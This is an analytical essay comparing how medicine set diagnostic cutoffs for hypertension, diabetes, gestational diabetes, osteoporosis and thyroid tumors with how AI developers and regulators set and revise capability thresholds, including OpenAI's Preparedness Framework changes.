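Developers can reply, with good reason, that regulators know less than they do. A developer sees its models first, has the records of every test and employs many of the people who can interpret them. A regulator without that expertise might set a threshold that makes no sense, or approve whatever report it receives.

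But Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. In the invented example, a developer could measure u, but a government is better placed to estimate a and d, so a company that sets a weapons threshold alone is guessing at two of the three numbers. This is a stronger argument for giving regulators a say in where the threshold lies than for having them run the tests. To check a developer's claim about u, regulators would still need staff who could repeat the tests and access to the developer's models.

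A threshold that makes sense when a legislature votes may be out of date before the law takes effect, and amending it can take years. The EU addresses this by letting the Commission update the compute threshold. Governments can also revoke rules quickly. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

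A tolerated level of risk should stay valid longer than a compute figure or a list of tests, because it doesn't depend on how developers build their models. A legislature could set that level and leave an agency to translate it into capability thresholds and update them. The agency would face much the same temptation as a developer whenever an important model approached a threshold, although it would not be selling the model.

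## How medicine draws a line where nature has none

A developer, legislature or agency that sets a capability threshold has to choose a level of ability, and people disagree about whether testing can determine the right one. If dangerous models differ in kind from safe ones, better tests will eventually find the boundary, and each revision of the definition can bring it closer to that boundary. But if danger rises gradually with ability, there is no boundary to find, and someone has to pick a point and defend it. Two British doctors had the same disagreement about blood pressure in the 1950s and 1960s.

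### Platt and Pickering

Robert Platt, a professor of medicine in Manchester, thought that essential hypertension (high blood pressure not explained by another disease) was a distinct inherited illness, perhaps caused by a single gene. If so, the population would contain two groups, one whose blood pressure climbs in middle age and one whose blood pressure hardly rises. George Pickering, later Regius Professor of Medicine at Oxford, thought that many genes affect blood pressure and that people with hypertension are those at the upper end of a continuous range. He and his co-authors wrote that, depending on where doctors draw the line, "we can make essential hypertension as common or as rare as we wish" (quoted in Pearce, *The Pickering-Platt debate*).

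Platt's theory predicted that a chart of many people's readings would have two humps, while Pickering's predicted one. But Platt's last paper on the subject covered only 350 siblings of 178 patients, and Pickering pointed out that extra humps can appear by chance in such a small sample. Pickering had far more readings, but he had to adjust them for age and sex, and Platt counted a different number of humps when he recalculated them. In a review of the collected papers, *Platt versus Pickering* (1985), Zanchetti notes that each man kept insisting that the other had the burden of proof. Both eventually softened their positions. Platt said that he had never expected the answer to be so simple, and Pickering allowed that a single gene might explain a small group of cases.

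Pickering's view won mainly because of evidence from outside the debate. Zanchetti credits population studies from the 1960s, which found that the risk of heart disease and stroke rose steadily with blood pressure, and trials in which lowering it helped patients. Life insurance records supported the same conclusion. The Office of Health Economics' *Hypertension* (1971) reported that the risk of death increased with each step up in pressure, even around 120/80, which no clinician would have called abnormal. Later genetic studies also supported Pickering, according to *Harnessing the power of genomics in hypertension*.

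Winning the argument did not settle whom to treat. Doctors who wanted to treat mildly raised blood pressure cited the continuous risk that Pickering had described, but Pickering strongly opposed treating such patients. Both sides could agree on how risk rises with blood pressure and still draw the line in different places, because they also had to judge how much risk justifies a lifetime of pills.

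An AI developer is in a worse position than Platt. Even if dangerous models did form a separate group, a sample of a dozen would be too small to show two humps. There is also some reason to expect the danger to rise steeply but without a clean break. Suppose an attack has ten steps, an amateur must get every one right, and a model gives the amateur the same chance of success at each. At 50% per step, the whole attack succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. Improving from 80% to 90% per step more than triples the chance that the attack succeeds. A steep stretch is a sensible place for a cutoff, even though a model just above the cutoff differs little from one just below.

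Because of that small difference, a developer can also always say that a model just over the line is practically harmless, and it will often be right. Doctors face the same problem with a patient one point over the blood pressure cutoff. They still use cutoffs because they have to decide whether to prescribe.

### Diabetes: from 140 to 126

Diabetes seemed more likely to have a natural threshold, because high blood sugar causes a fairly specific injury. It damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called retinopathy, and doctors can look for the damage directly.

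In 1979 the National Diabetes Data Group, an American expert panel, set the first modern cutoff at 140 milligrams of glucose per deciliter of blood plasma (mg/dL) after a fast, and admitted that it had made "an arbitrary decision". The International Expert Committee's report on the A1C assay (2009) explains that the group relied on how glucose levels were distributed and on which levels tended to precede diabetes with obvious symptoms. It did not use evidence from the eyes. Glucose levels among the Pima, a Native American people with very high rates of diabetes, do form the two humps Platt was looking for. But researchers could have placed the dividing point for fasting glucose anywhere from 120 to 160 mg/dL, and most other populations have only one hump.

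In 1997 another expert committee lowered the cutoff to 126. The *Follow-up report on the diagnosis of diabetes mellitus* (2003) gives two reasons. The first was based on harm, since retinopathy, a form of eye damage, seemed to become more common from about that level. The committee also wanted the two standard tests to agree, with the fasting test finding roughly as many cases as the one that measures glucose two hours after a sugary drink.

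Even the eye data needed interpretation. The World Health Organization's *Definition and diagnosis of diabetes mellitus and intermediate hyperglycemia* (2006) describes the usual method. Researchers divide people into ten equal groups by glucose level, find the group in which retinopathy rises, and can put the cutoff at either the lower edge or the middle of that group. The lower edge gave cutoffs of only 106 to 110 in the three studies behind the 1997 change, or 108 to 115 when people already known to have diabetes were excluded. A different study, which followed people for 11 years to see who developed retinopathy, gave 126. The committee's number was defensible, but another committee could have chosen a different one from the same data.

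In 2008 Tien Wong and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that they could find no clear break. In *Retina Today* the same year, Wong and his co-author Gerald Liew criticized the three older studies, one for relying on a doctor looking into the eye with an ophthalmoscope and the other two for relying on a single photograph that captured only a small part of the retina. The new study used several photographs of each eye from more than 11,000 adults in Australia and the United States. Graders examined the photographs without knowing who had diabetes.

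In the Blue Mountains Eye Study, one of the three Australian and American groups, 54 of the 172 people at or above 126 had retinopathy, or 31%. Of the 2,990 people below the cutoff, 310 had it, or 10%. Retinopathy was therefore three times as common at or above the cutoff, but 85% of the people who had it were below. Across the three groups, the cutoff's sensitivity was between 15% and 39%, while the older studies put it above 80%. Liew and Wong suggest that the older examinations detected only the more severe damage.

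A similar thing can happen with AI tests. If testers use weak elicitation, they miss a model's partial ability, and the ability seems to appear suddenly when a later model is strong enough to show it anyway. A developer that mistook this jump for a natural boundary would set its threshold too high.

The 2008 result did not discredit the cutoff, because mild retinal damage has other causes, such as high blood pressure, and many of the people below the line probably did not have diabetic damage. *Glycemic thresholds for diabetes-specific retinopathy* (Colagiuri, Lee and colleagues, 2011), which Wong co-authored, pooled nine studies with almost 45,000 participants and counted only moderate or worse retinopathy. It was rare below 108 and began to rise noticeably in a narrow range of about 115 to 122. Colagiuri and colleagues suggested lowering the cutoff to 117. *The Association of Retinopathy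 and Plasma Glucose and HbA1c* also found a threshold in a Chinese population, although 15% of those with retinopathy had normal glucose.

So whether diabetes has a natural threshold depends partly on which harm researchers count. The risk of any damage rises gradually with blood sugar, but the risk of serious damage tends to rise more steeply around a level slightly below the official cutoff. *Endocrinology concepts for diabetic retinopathy care* (2026) lists that cutoff as still 126 in the American criteria. Keeping an imperfect number lets doctors compare patients and studies across decades.

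### Prediabetes and the WHO's refusal

The 1997 committee also named a range between normal and diabetic called impaired fasting glucose, which most people know as prediabetes. In 2003 the American Diabetes Association lowered the bottom of that range, but the World Health Organization (WHO) declined to follow.

| Year | Body | Fasting glucose for diabetes | Start of prediabetes zone |
|---|---|---|---|
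| 1979 | National Diabetes Data Group | 140 mg/dL | None based on fasting glucose alone |
| 1997 | American expert committee | 126 mg/dL | 110 mg/dL |
| 2003 | American Diabetes Association | 126 mg/dL | 100 mg/dL |
| 2006 | WHO | 126 mg/dL | 110 mg/dL |

The Americans had looked for the cutoff with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity for predicting diabetes within five years. This method contains a strong judgment about which errors matter, although it sounds neutral. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 will develop diabetes, and a lower cutoff would take in 20 more people. If two of those 20 will develop diabetes, sensitivity rises by two points (2 out of 100), specificity falls by two points (18 out of 900), and the sum stays the same. The method therefore lowers the cutoff until the people right at the line have a 10% risk, the average for the whole group. It labels everyone whose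 glucose puts them at above-average risk, regardless of whether the average is high or low, how much harm the label does them, or whether treatment would help.

WHO objected to choosing a cutoff on purely statistical grounds. Its experts noted that the people newly included would have about a 15% chance of developing diabetes within five years, compared with 30% for those already included. They knew of no evidence that treating the new group would prevent diabetes, and they worried that labeling so many more people would burden patients and health systems. In one middle-aged American population, a cutoff of about 106 flagged 20% of people and caught half of the future cases. Lowering it to 100 doubled the share of people flagged to 40%, but raised the share of future cases caught to only 70%.

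A later study of 5,452 members of an Oregon health plan found a modest risk in the disputed range. People whose first abnormal reading was between 100 and 109 developed diabetes at a rate of 1.3% a year, according to NEJM Clinician. The Americans could still be right, because a cheap and harmless intervention might be worthwhile even at that level of risk. But the case for a lower cutoff then depends on the intervention, which their statistical method left out.

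WHO called its own choice "somewhat arbitrary" too, and suggested replacing the category with a risk score that combined glucose with other factors. In 2009, the International Expert Committee expected doctors to phase out the prediabetes categories as they moved to a newer blood test. Yet American doctors still use a range of 100 to 125 in 2026. A continuous score may describe the risk better, but a clinic still has to decide whom to call in. An AI developer could publish both a score to inform outsiders and a cutoff to trigger action.

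### Repeating the test

A person's blood sugar varies from day to day, and a sample can lose glucose while it waits in the laboratory. Doctors therefore confirm a diabetes diagnosis with a second test on another day, unless the patient has symptoms and very high glucose. Researchers conducting surveys usually skip this step. WHO reports that when they do repeat the test, they confirm only about 75% of the cases found the first time. Results in the narrow zones between normal and diabetic are even less stable, because a person can leave them in either direction. In two studies that retested people within six weeks, 51% and 64% of those with impaired fasting glucose still had it. For the corresponding zone on the two-hour test, the range was 33% to 48%.

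Suppose 100 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a test catches 90% of them and correctly clears 95% of everyone else. The test will give 90 correct positives and 45 false ones, so a third of the diagnoses will be wrong. If doctors retest everyone who was positive and the errors are independent, about 81 correct positives and two false ones remain, but the number of missed patients rises from 10 to 19. Likewise, retesting only the AI models that appear to have crossed a threshold makes premature declarations much rarer but misses more real crossings.

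In AI testing, it is hard to make errors independent. Running the same test twice can correct for luck, but leaked answers will raise the score both times and weak elicitation will lower it both times. The International Expert Committee advised doctors not to mix tests when diagnosing diabetes, because different tests don't identify exactly the same people. An AI developer may need to mix tests to some extent, as OpenAI did when it replaced ExploitBench with a test built from newer flaws. A reasonable compromise would be to use new tasks of the same kind, chosen under a rule written beforehand.

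Developers also have to commit to a number of repeat tests. Suppose a model is right at the cutoff and has an even chance of passing each time. A developer that requires two passes in a row will declare a crossing only 25% of the time, and one that requires three will do so only 12.5% of the time. A company that retests unwelcome results and accepts welcome ones can avoid declaring a crossing for almost any borderline model without changing its policy. Developers should therefore retest models that fall just short as well, and keep safeguards on a model that has passed once while they wait for the second result.

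The exception for patients with symptoms also applies fairly well to AI. Once Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and adapted its attack to the official version, OpenAI didn't need another test to confirm that it could attack a browser. A repeat test is most useful when the first result is only an indirect sign of the ability, as most results in biology are.

### Gestational diabetes

Some pregnant women develop high blood sugar, called gestational diabetes, which can make the baby grow too large and the birth more dangerous. *Gestational Diabetes Mellitus*, a review of the diagnostic criteria, explains that O'Sullivan and Mahan based the first widely used criteria, from 1964, on the mother's risk of developing diabetes after the birth rather than on risks to the baby, and diagnosed women who had at least two readings well above the average.

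The Hyperglycemia and Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes (HAPO) study later examined the risks to the pregnancy itself and found that they rose continuously with the mother's glucose, with no break in the curve where a cutoff could go. An international association of diabetes researchers therefore had to choose one. It set the cutoff at the glucose levels where the odds of harms such as a very large baby were 1.75 times the odds at average glucose.

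The figure of 1.75 came from a judgment about how much extra risk deserves a diagnosis, not from the data alone. If a woman with average glucose has a 10% chance of a very large baby, odds 1.75 times as high mean a chance of about 16%. A factor of 1.5 would have meant 14%, and a factor of 2 about 18%, and either could have been chosen instead. In 2013 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health declined to adopt the new criteria because it lacked good evidence that diagnosing many more women would improve outcomes for them or their babies. Britain's guideline body, NICE, later chose another set of thresholds, as Meek, Lewis and colleagues (2015) note in *Diagnosis of gestational diabetes mellitus*.

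Crowther, Samuel, McCowan and colleagues (2022) then tested the choice directly in New Zealand. In *Lower versus Higher Glycemic Criteria for Diagnosis of Gestational Diabetes*, they randomly assigned 4,061 pregnant women to one of two sets of criteria. Doctors diagnosed diabetes from a fasting glucose of 92 mg/dL in one group and 99 in the other, and the cutoffs after a sugary drink also differed. Women who met their group's criteria received the usual care, including diet advice, glucose monitoring and drugs if needed.

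| Outcome | Lower cutoffs | Higher cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Women diagnosed | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| Very large babies | 8.8% | 8.9% |
| Women given drugs for diabetes | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| Labor induced | 33.7% | 30.2% |
| Newborns treated for low blood sugar | 10.7% | 8.4% |

The lower cutoffs produced two and a half times as many diagnoses but almost exactly the same share of very large babies. More newborns received treatment for low blood sugar, probably because hospitals routinely check the babies of mothers with the diagnosis. Michael Greene of Harvard wrote in an editorial that the perfect line "has yet to be drawn", as quoted in Contemporary OB/GYN's *No difference in outcomes with lower glycemic threshold for diagnosing gestational diabetes*. The title of an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia* was firmer: *Recent trial results validate previous concerns about the IADPSG criteria*.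 The IADPSG criteria are the lower cutoffs.

But supporters of the lower cutoffs can reasonably emphasize a second result from the trial. The choice of criteria made a difference only for women whose glucose fell between the two sets of cutoffs. Of those women, 195 were diagnosed and treated, and 178 were not. Very large babies were born to 6.2% of the treated women and 18.0% of the untreated. One treated woman developed preeclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure, compared with ten of the untreated. The drawback was that doctors induced labor more often, in 57% of the treated women compared with 30% of the untreated.

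These results can be reconciled because women whose test results fell between the cutoffs made up only about 9% of the trial. If treatment lowered their chance of a very large baby by 12 percentage points, the average across all the women would fall by only about 1 point. Crowther and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a drop of 2.9 points, so it could easily miss one that small. Among the remaining women, for whom the criteria made no difference, those assigned to the lower cutoffs happened to have slightly more large babies, which canceled most of the gain. The trial is good evidence that the lower cutoffs don't greatly improve outcomes across the whole population. It is also decent but less certain evidence that treatment helps the women the two sides disagree about.

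New Zealand still used the higher cutoffs when *Potential Impact of Revising the Diagnostic Criteria for Gestational Diabetes* reanalyzed the trial in 2026. Randomized trials are the best kind of evidence medicine has, but even one that compared two cutoffs left a committee to judge how much benefit justifies how much treatment.

### Osteoporosis

Bones become less dense with age and break more easily, but *The observation that older men suffer from hip fracture at DXA T-scores* notes that there is no natural density at which fractures begin. Scanners also differ, so doctors use a T-score, which compares a patient with healthy young adults measured on the same type of machine:

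T = (patient's bone density − young adult average) / young adult standard deviation

In 1994 a WHO group defined osteoporosis as a T-score of −2.5 or lower, meaning bone density at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* describes this cutoff as a pragmatic compromise. Fracture risk roughly doubles with each standard deviation below that average, and WHO wanted to identify as many women as possible who would later have a fracture without labeling too many who never would. The cutoff covered about 30% of women past menopause, which *The challenges of diagnosing osteoporosis and the limitations of currently available tools* says matched their lifetime risk of such a fracture.

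Matching the two percentages doesn't ensure that the definition covers the right women. Among 1,000 women, for example, 300 might go on to have a fracture and 300 might get the label. If the label covers half of the women who will have a fracture, which is roughly what later data suggest, 150 of the labeled women will have one and 150 won't. Another 150 women will have a fracture without getting the label, so the definition is wrong about 300 women even though the totals match.

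WHO expected to adjust the cutoff as evidence accumulated, but it has stayed the same for more than 25 years. Some doctors have responded by separating the diagnosis from the decision to treat. The Austrian Society for Bone and Mineral Research's *Osteoporosis* (2024) keeps −2.5 as the definition but strongly recommends against using it as the threshold for treatment. This lets doctors use newer evidence about who benefits from drugs without changing the definition of the disease. AI developers could similarly keep a capability threshold fixed and revise the safeguards required when a model crosses it, provided they are open about any safeguards they weaken.

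### Anchoring an AI threshold

Medical committees have justified cutoffs by the harm that occurs above them, by the benefit of treating people above them, and by the number of people a cutoff would label as having the condition. Each justification would require different evidence if applied to an AI capability.

Retinopathy is a useful harm for setting the diabetes threshold because it is specific to diabetes, at least in its more severe forms, common enough to count, and detectable long before most patients go blind. An AI catastrophe has none of these advantages, so a developer needs to measure a lesser harm or a harmless stand-in. It could measure how often amateurs complete a safe laboratory task with help from each of several models, from weak to strong, and look for the range of capability where success rises fastest. Each model gives only one point on that curve, but older models or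 restricted versions of new ones could supply the others if the testers put the same effort into each. In cybersecurity, the developer could count how many hardened test systems each model breaks into within a fixed time.

The developer would also have to decide beforehand how to read the curve, because a cutoff can move depending on whether it is based on the edge or the middle of a group. It should also state the added danger in absolute terms. Multiplying the odds by 1.75 matters a good deal if the starting chance is 10%, since it raises that chance to about 16%. If an amateur's starting chance of making a weapon is one in 10,000, the same increase raises it to less than two in 10,000. Karnofsky's tripwire avoids this problem because it is set at a 10% chance of success, while OpenAI's definition of High does not, because it refers to a significant increase in existing risk.

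**Benefit from safeguards.** Nobody can repeat the New Zealand trial with AI models, because there aren't 4,000 of them and a single release can reach everyone. But a developer could randomly give some testers a guarded version of a model and others an unguarded one, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in for an attack. It could also randomly assign the two versions to network defenders and measure how much legitimate work the safeguards block. These trials would improve the estimates of benefit and cost in Pauker and Kassirer's formula, although they couldn't show how often real attackers would try.

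The New Zealand trial also shows which cases to examine when choosing between two cutoffs. Only the cases between them are classified differently, so a developer choosing between two definitions should list the models that one would put over the line and the other under it. It can then spend its testing budget on those models. If there are none, the choice is easiest to make because it doesn't affect any model yet.

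**A tolerable count** sets the threshold so that only as many models cross it as staff can examine or guard properly. This method needs the least science, since a developer or regulator only has to know that number. It suits an alert threshold, where the number of qualified testers is a real limit, but it is a poor basis for the main threshold. The bone density of a population changes slowly, whereas every leading AI model could gain a dangerous ability within the same year. A developer that had tied its threshold to a fixed share of models would then have to raise it just when it was most needed.

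WHO points out that if doctors call anyone more than two standard deviations above the average abnormal, they will always find about 2.5% of people abnormal, however sick the population is. The T-score for bone density avoids this by comparing older women with young adults instead of with each other. An AI threshold defined relative to current models has the same defect, which Anthropic addresses in a similar way by using a fixed 2023 baseline for its weapons thresholds.

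A committee can combine these justifications, as WHO did with prediabetes, but it has to say which ones it used. Wong and colleagues could challenge the diabetes cutoff because the 1997 committee had tied it to retinal damage, which they could photograph. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to attacks on "many" hardened systems, which gives outsiders less to check. OpenAI could replace "many" with an estimate of how many such systems an attacker would have to break into to cause severe harm, and publish its reasons.

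## What redefinition does to measured prevalence

Supporters of fixed thresholds think that a developer who moves a threshold makes it impossible to compare this year's models with last year's. Supporters of open revision think readers can still compare them as long as the developer explains the change. In medicine, moving a cutoff has often badly damaged the statistics, but careful analysts could repair most of the damage when somebody had kept the original measurements.

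### Five points on a scale

Suppose test scores are normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 2.3% of people score above a cutoff of 130. If a committee lowers the cutoff to 125, the share rises to 4.8%, which more than doubles the number of cases even though no one's score has changed. Slightly more than half of the people above the new cutoff are within five points of it, so the typical case is now mild.

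The same two percentages would appear if the cutoff stayed at 130 and everyone's score rose by five points. Someone who sees only the percentages can't tell whether the definition or the population changed.

The effect also depends on where the line starts. Lowering it from 105 to 100 raises the share from 37% to 50%, which adds five times as many people as the first move but increases the number of cases by only about a third. Lowering it from 145 to 140 adds only a quarter of a percentage point but almost triples the number of cases. Moves far out in the tail therefore distort a trend the most, even though they affect far fewer people than moves near the middle. Capability thresholds usually start in the tail, because developers set them above what existing models can do.

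Real populations don't follow the curve exactly, so the same shift in a cutoff can have very different effects in different places. Bandovas, Leal and colleagues (2022), in *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, report that lower cutoffs for prediabetes raised its measured prevalence from 26% to 31% in the United States and from 26% to 50% in China. A much larger share of adults in China than in the United States must have been just under the old cutoff.

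After a definition changes, it can be hard to tell why measured prevalence rose or fell. American monitoring programs recorded autism in 6.7 of every 1,000 children in 2000 and 18.5 in 2016. Bandovas and colleagues suspect that broader definitions explain the rise, but say clinicians may also have been looking harder. We can't tell from the counts alone how much each contributed, or whether autism itself became more common.

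### Four conditions at once

In 1999 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin of Dartmouth Medical School calculated what would happen if American doctors adopted lower cutoffs for four common conditions. They published the results in *Effective Clinical Practice*, and the trade magazine *Meetings & Conventions* summarized them in *HEALTH BEAT* (1999). *Changing The Rules*, which they later wrote with Welch, describes three of the cutoffs.

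| Condition | Change in cutoff | New cases | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Fasting glucose from 140 to 126 mg/dL | 1.7 million | 14% |
| High blood pressure | From 160/100 to 140/90 | 13.5 million | 35% |
| High cholesterol | Total cholesterol from 240 to 200 mg/dL | 42.6 million | 86% |
| Overweight | Lower body mass index | 29.5 million | 42% |

Together the changes would have raised the share of adults with at least one of the conditions from 58% to 75%. The new cases add up to 87.3 million, but this total greatly overstates the number of new patients because many people gained two labels at once or already had one. If each new case were a different new patient, a rise of 17 percentage points would imply a country with more than 500 million adults. Counting "crossings" across several AI risk areas has the same problem, since one strong model can account for three of them.

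The new cholesterol threshold produced the largest increase because 200 is close to the American average. People between 200 and 240 greatly outnumber those with much higher levels and have less to gain from treatment. In one large trial of people in roughly that range, about 5% of untreated participants had a first major heart event within five years, compared with 3% of those who took a drug. The drug therefore helped about two in every 100 people who took it.

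Welch and colleagues extended those rates over 24 years and estimated that treatment would help eight people in 100, that 14 would have a heart event anyway, and that the other 78, whom they call overdiagnosed, would never have had one. They assumed that a person's yearly risk stays the same from age 58 to 82. It actually rises, so the true number of overdiagnosed people is probably lower, but even a generous correction would still leave many.

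The blood pressure figures are a little different from the others because the change behind them was mainly in what doctors were supposed to do. An American committee had already recommended treating mild hypertension but allowed doctors to withhold drugs from patients without organ damage or other major risk factors. In 1997 it firmly advised drugs for everyone with mild hypertension. Welch and colleagues reasonably say that this "effectively redefined" the condition that requires treatment, but a patient at 150/95 could also have been diagnosed before the change.

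### More diagnoses, few more prescriptions

In 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the cutoff for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. *Potential U.S. Population Impact* (Muntner, Carey and colleagues, 2017) applied the old and new rules to the same 9,623 people from a national survey.

| Share of US adults | Older guideline | 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
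| Have hypertension | 31.9% | 45.6% |
| Should take drugs for it | 34.3% | 36.2% |

The share of adults with the diagnosis rose by 13.7 percentage points, or about 31 million people, but the share recommended drugs rose by only 1.9 points, or about 4 million. The increases differed because the guideline used different rules for diagnosis and treatment. It defined hypertension as 130/80 or above. It recommended drugs for anyone at 140/90 or above, and for people at 130/80 or above who also had a high risk of heart disease, for instance because of diabetes, kidney disease or a poor score on a risk calculator. As a result, 9.4% of adults had a diagnosis but were advised only to change their habits. The older guideline had recommended drugs for more people than met its definition of hypertension, because it included some high-risk patients below its cutoff.

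The new guideline also made existing treatment look worse. Among people taking blood pressure drugs, the share above the recommended target rose from 39.0% to 53.4%. A newspaper could truthfully have reported that most treated patients now had poorly controlled blood pressure, although their readings had not changed.

In 2025 the two organizations kept the 130/80 line but changed the advice on treatment. Low-risk patients between 130/80 and 140/90 should now take drugs if three to six months of healthier habits don't lower their blood pressure. Sayed, Peterson and Navar (2026), in *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines*, estimate that this could make up to 19.0 million more untreated adults eligible. Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Thresholds*, found hardly any change, from 36.4% of adults to 36.6%. The results differ mainly because Metlock and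 colleagues left out people who would get drugs only if healthier habits failed. When Sayed and colleagues excluded this group, they also found almost no change.

So the 2017 revision gave many people a diagnosis but had little effect on prescriptions. Eight years later, some of the same people became candidates for drugs though their diagnosis had not changed. A count of patients with hypertension would have exaggerated the first revision's effect on treatment and missed the second revision's effect.

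AI companies usually tie the response more closely to the label. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. But two models with the same rating can have very different protections, so the number of High models is a poor measure of how well a company guards them.

### When every group improves and no patient does

A redefinition can distort comparisons within categories as well as case counts. In *The Will Rogers Phenomenon*, Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival had improved in each of the three main stages, which looked like evidence of better treatment.

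Much of the improvement came from better scans. By 1977 doctors could find small secondary tumors that their predecessors had missed, so they moved some patients from an early stage to a later one. Those patients were sicker than the others in the early group but healthier than most in the late group, so moving them raised average survival in both.

| Stage | Survival in months, old scans | Average | Survival in months, new scans | Average |
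|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60, 48, 24 | 44 | 60, 48 | 54 |
| Late | 12, 8, 4 | 8 | 24, 12, 8, 4 | 12 |
| All patients | | 26 | | 26 |

Only the patient who survives 24 months changes groups. Average survival rises by ten months in the early-stage group and by four in the late-stage group, yet all six patients live as long as before. This happens whenever the survival time of the patient who moves falls between the two groups' averages. The effect is called the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the humorist's joke, quoted in *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race*, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

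Moving patients between groups can't change the average for everyone, but Feinstein and colleagues found that overall survival had improved too. They attributed this to the 1977 patients entering the record at a more favorable point in their illness. When they sorted both sets of patients by symptoms, which new scanners couldn't alter, survival was similar in the two sets.

The problem still complicates judgments about surgeons forty years later. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure* examines a rule that grades lung cancer operations by how thoroughly the surgeon samples the lymph nodes. Thorough sampling finds more hidden cancer and puts those patients in a later stage category, so survival within each stage would improve even if the extra sampling helped nobody. The article recommends giving more weight to survival among all patients combined.

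A developer could produce the same illusion with AI models. Suppose it has three models below High, with 1, 2 and 6 serious misuse cases per million users, and two High models, with 10 and 14. The averages are 3 and 12. If the developer lowers the cutoff so that the model with 6 cases counts as High, the averages fall to 1.5 and 10. Both groups now look safer, even though no model's misuse rate has changed. Raising the cutoff again would make both groups look more dangerous. Neither change would be dishonest in itself, but a chart of incidents by rating would be useless for comparing the periods before and after the change.

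### A cancer that stopped being a cancer

Doctors sometimes narrow definitions too. Until 2016, they classified a certain slow-growing thyroid tumor, enclosed in a capsule, as a form of papillary thyroid cancer. *Nomenclature Revision for Encapsulated Follicular Variant of Papillary Thyroid Carcinoma* (Nikiforov, Seethala, Tallini et al., 2016) proposed that these tumors should no longer count as cancer if they had not invaded nearby tissue. It gave the noninvasive tumors a name without the word "carcinoma", usually shortened to NIFTP.

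According to *The Overdiagnosis of Thyroid Micropapillary Carcinoma*, the committee followed 109 patients for 10 to 26 years and recorded no recurrence, spread or death. This doesn't prove that the risk is zero, because a true risk of 2.7% would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 109 patients. But the committee had seen what happened to the people it was about to reclassify, while many committees widen a definition without that evidence.

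Estimates of how many people the change affects have fallen. *Noninvasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm with Papillary-Like Nuclear Features in Asian Practice* reports that Nikiforov and colleagues expected it to affect more than 45,000 people a year worldwide, because 18.6% of the papillary thyroid cancers they reviewed at four American and Italian institutions fit the new description. A later analysis of 50 studies, reported in *Non‐Invasive Follicular Thyroid Neoplasm With Papillary‐Like Nuclear Features (NIFTPs)*, put the share at 6.0% and the number at over 30,000. The share was above 9% in North America and Europe but only 2.1% in Asia. The four institutions were a poor guide to the worldwide share, and an AI developer that estimates the effect of a new definition from its own models could be just as far off about other developers' models.

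Narrowing a definition distorts the statistics in the opposite direction. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients with papillary thyroid cancer die of it, a death rate of 2.0%, and 60 of the 1,000 have the harmless kind of tumor, which kills none of them. After the renaming, there are 940 cancer patients and still 20 deaths, so recorded cases fall and the death rate rises to 2.1%, although no patient's health has changed. *The Incidence Trend and Management of Thyroid Cancer* reports that one center began counting these tumors as benign after 2017, and suggests this as one possible reason the center's cancer numbers fell.

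The renaming has also changed treatment less than one might expect from the new name. Pathologists can identify NIFTP with certainty only after a surgeon has removed it, and many doctors still treat it like cancer.

In South Korea, measured thyroid cancer rose sharply without a new definition. A screening program between 1999 and 2008 encouraged ultrasound scans of people without symptoms. Bandovas and colleagues report that the recorded incidence of papillary thyroid cancer rose 15-fold while deaths from thyroid cancer stayed the same. The unchanged death count was the best evidence that the rise came mostly from increased screening. AI developers who improve their elicitation may see a similar jump in measured dangerous abilities, but they have no count of catastrophes to check it against.

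### OpenAI's missing levels

OpenAI changed both the levels and the categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original version (OpenAI, 2023) had four levels, from Low to Critical, and applied them to cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The revision kept only High and Critical and applied them to the three areas that OpenAI still tracks, which reduced the number of possible ratings from 16 to six.

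| Ability | Level under the 2023 text | Level since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More than doubling the speed of skilled hackers at key tasks | Medium | None until it reaches High |
| Helping experts make a known biological weapon | Medium | None until it reaches High |
| Helping people with basic training make a radiological weapon | High | None, now a research category |
| Surviving and copying itself with minimal human instruction | Critical | None, now a research category |
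| Persuading almost anyone to act against their own interest | Critical | None, now outside the framework |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains these changes. The company wanted each level to trigger a specific duty, as High and Critical do. It also wanted to track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet these criteria went into the research categories, where OpenAI develops tests without assigning levels. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

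The case for dropping Low and Medium is fairly good if a threshold's only purpose is to trigger safeguards, because under the old rules OpenAI could still release a model that had moved from Low to Medium. But the lower levels also let outsiders see when models were getting closer to High. Now a model that would have been rated Low and one that would have been rated Medium both simply count as below High. In April 2026, Google DeepMind instead added a level for less extreme risks.

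Removing persuasion is harder to defend. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society has to handle many forms of persuasion, but he points out that no societal response could cope with a model that met the old definition of Critical. He seems right, because limits on campaigning deal with ordinary political messages, and a model able to talk almost anyone into harming themselves would be dangerous in many other settings. OpenAI could have kept the top level and dropped the others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does include risk tiers for harmful manipulation, but anyone who reads only the Preparedness Framework would miss them.

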